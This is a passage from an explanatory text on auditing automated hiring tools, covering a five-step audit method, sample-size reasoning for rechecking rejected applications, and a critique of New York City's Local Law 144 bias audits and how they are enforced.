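1. Map the stages. The auditor lists every point where an applicant can drop out or lose priority, including knockout questions, parsing errors and the position where readers stop. The map should show who can change each setting. It should also include people who withdraw, who made up most of those invited to micro1's AI interview.
2. Log what each reader saw. The company saves the whole list in the order displayed, with the scores, the software version and a note of which files the reader opened. A log of final decisions alone cannot show an applicant's position or who appeared beside her.
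3. Compare pass rates at each stage, and for the whole process. A large gap tells the auditor where to look next.
4. Rerun the software with altered inputs. The auditor changes one detail of an application, such as a name or the country of a degree, and records how far it moves. Running the original twice shows how much it moves anyway. Changing only names would miss software that marks down a university attended mostly by members of B.
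5. Read a random sample from below the cutoff. The readers should not know the scores, and the sample should be mixed with applications from the top 100 so that they cannot guess which ones the software rejected.

Only the last step can find a good applicant whom the software missed. It avoids the problem of selective labels, as does opening a random sample of low-scoring child-protection reports.

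How much the sample can show depends mostly on its size. If a share *p* of the unseen remainder was wrongly excluded, the chance that *n* randomly chosen applications contain none of those people is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 10% and *n* = 30, that is 4%. So when 30 applications contain no mistake, up to about 10% of the 900 unread applicants, or 90 people, could still be good ones whom the software missed. A clean sample of 300 lowers the limit to about 1%, or nine people. (A quick way to get these limits is to divide three by the sample size.)

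If the readers find three mistakes among 30 applications, the best estimate is 90 mistakes in the whole remainder, with a plausible range of about 20 to 240. That range is too wide for comparing two rankers, but it easily justifies looking further.

At two minutes per application, reading 30 takes an hour and reading 300 takes ten hours. That is three times as long as the recruiter spent on her original 100, so few employers would do it for every vacancy. An employer with ten similar vacancies could read 30 applications from each. If the reader found no errors in those 300, that would limit the average error rate to about 1%, though one vacancy could still be much worse than the others.

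### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required a much narrower kind of audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

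The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a different conclusion. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer could consider only how the recruiter chooses among her 100 applicants and conclude that the score is one factor among many, even though it was the only factor for the other 900.

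For tools that select people, the audit compares the share of each group selected. For tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the *median*, the middle score in the sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cutoffs, which may be far from the median. The opening example shows how much this can matter:

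| Position in the ranking | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (the recruiter reads these) | 80 | 20 |
| 101–500 | 170 | 230 |
| Total above the median | 250 | 250 |

The required audit would give both groups the same rate, a ratio of 1.00, but the ratio is 0.25 at the position where the recruiter stops reading.

The law also omits age, disability and pregnancy, and lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An audit can pool data from many employers, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them and does not require employers to change a tool because of the results. The law also does not cover the whole hiring process, so auditors don't have to examine what happens before or after the tool scores applicants.

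Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took six people hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found only 13 separate reports. These numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law, because an employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

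In 53% of the audits, at least one group's rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. The published ratios could be too high or too low, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool's selection rate for women could be anywhere from 33% (none of the 20 selected) to 50% (all selected). Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below four-fifths. The 70% figure assumes in each case that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, which is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data resemble the rest, the figure is 28%.

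Some audits used invented data. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results show nothing about how the tool treats real people.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

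The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. But if most complaints about hiring software went to the wrong office, the department would receive few of them however many employers broke the law. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same main findings.

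### Cost, privacy and small employers

The five steps require much more of employers than Local Law 144 does, and they add legal risk. A company that finds a gap of 16% to 4% has created evidence that an applicant could use in court. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which would keep the findings confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also hides the results from the people affected. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring every employer to publish its pass rates for each stage, so that honest employers would not be the only ones disclosing them.

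Comparing pass rates also requires sensitive data. Applicants may not want to tell a possible employer their race or disability, and a recruiter should not see the answers. The employer can store them separately, give the auditor only the totals and show how far the missing answers could change each ratio. Estimating race from names, as in a study of American tax audits, avoids asking but misclassifies some people. Reading rejected applications is less intrusive, because applicants sent them to be read, though the employer has to keep them for longer and should remove names and addresses before the review.

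Small employers often have too few applicants to compare groups. If 30 people apply for a job and four of them belong to a minority, one person's result changes that group's pass rate by 25 percentage points. Vendors can combine the figures of many small customers, provided they report each cutoff separately and say whose data they used. The employer can still do the last step, which requires no demographic data or help from the vendor, because reading 30 applications takes about an hour.
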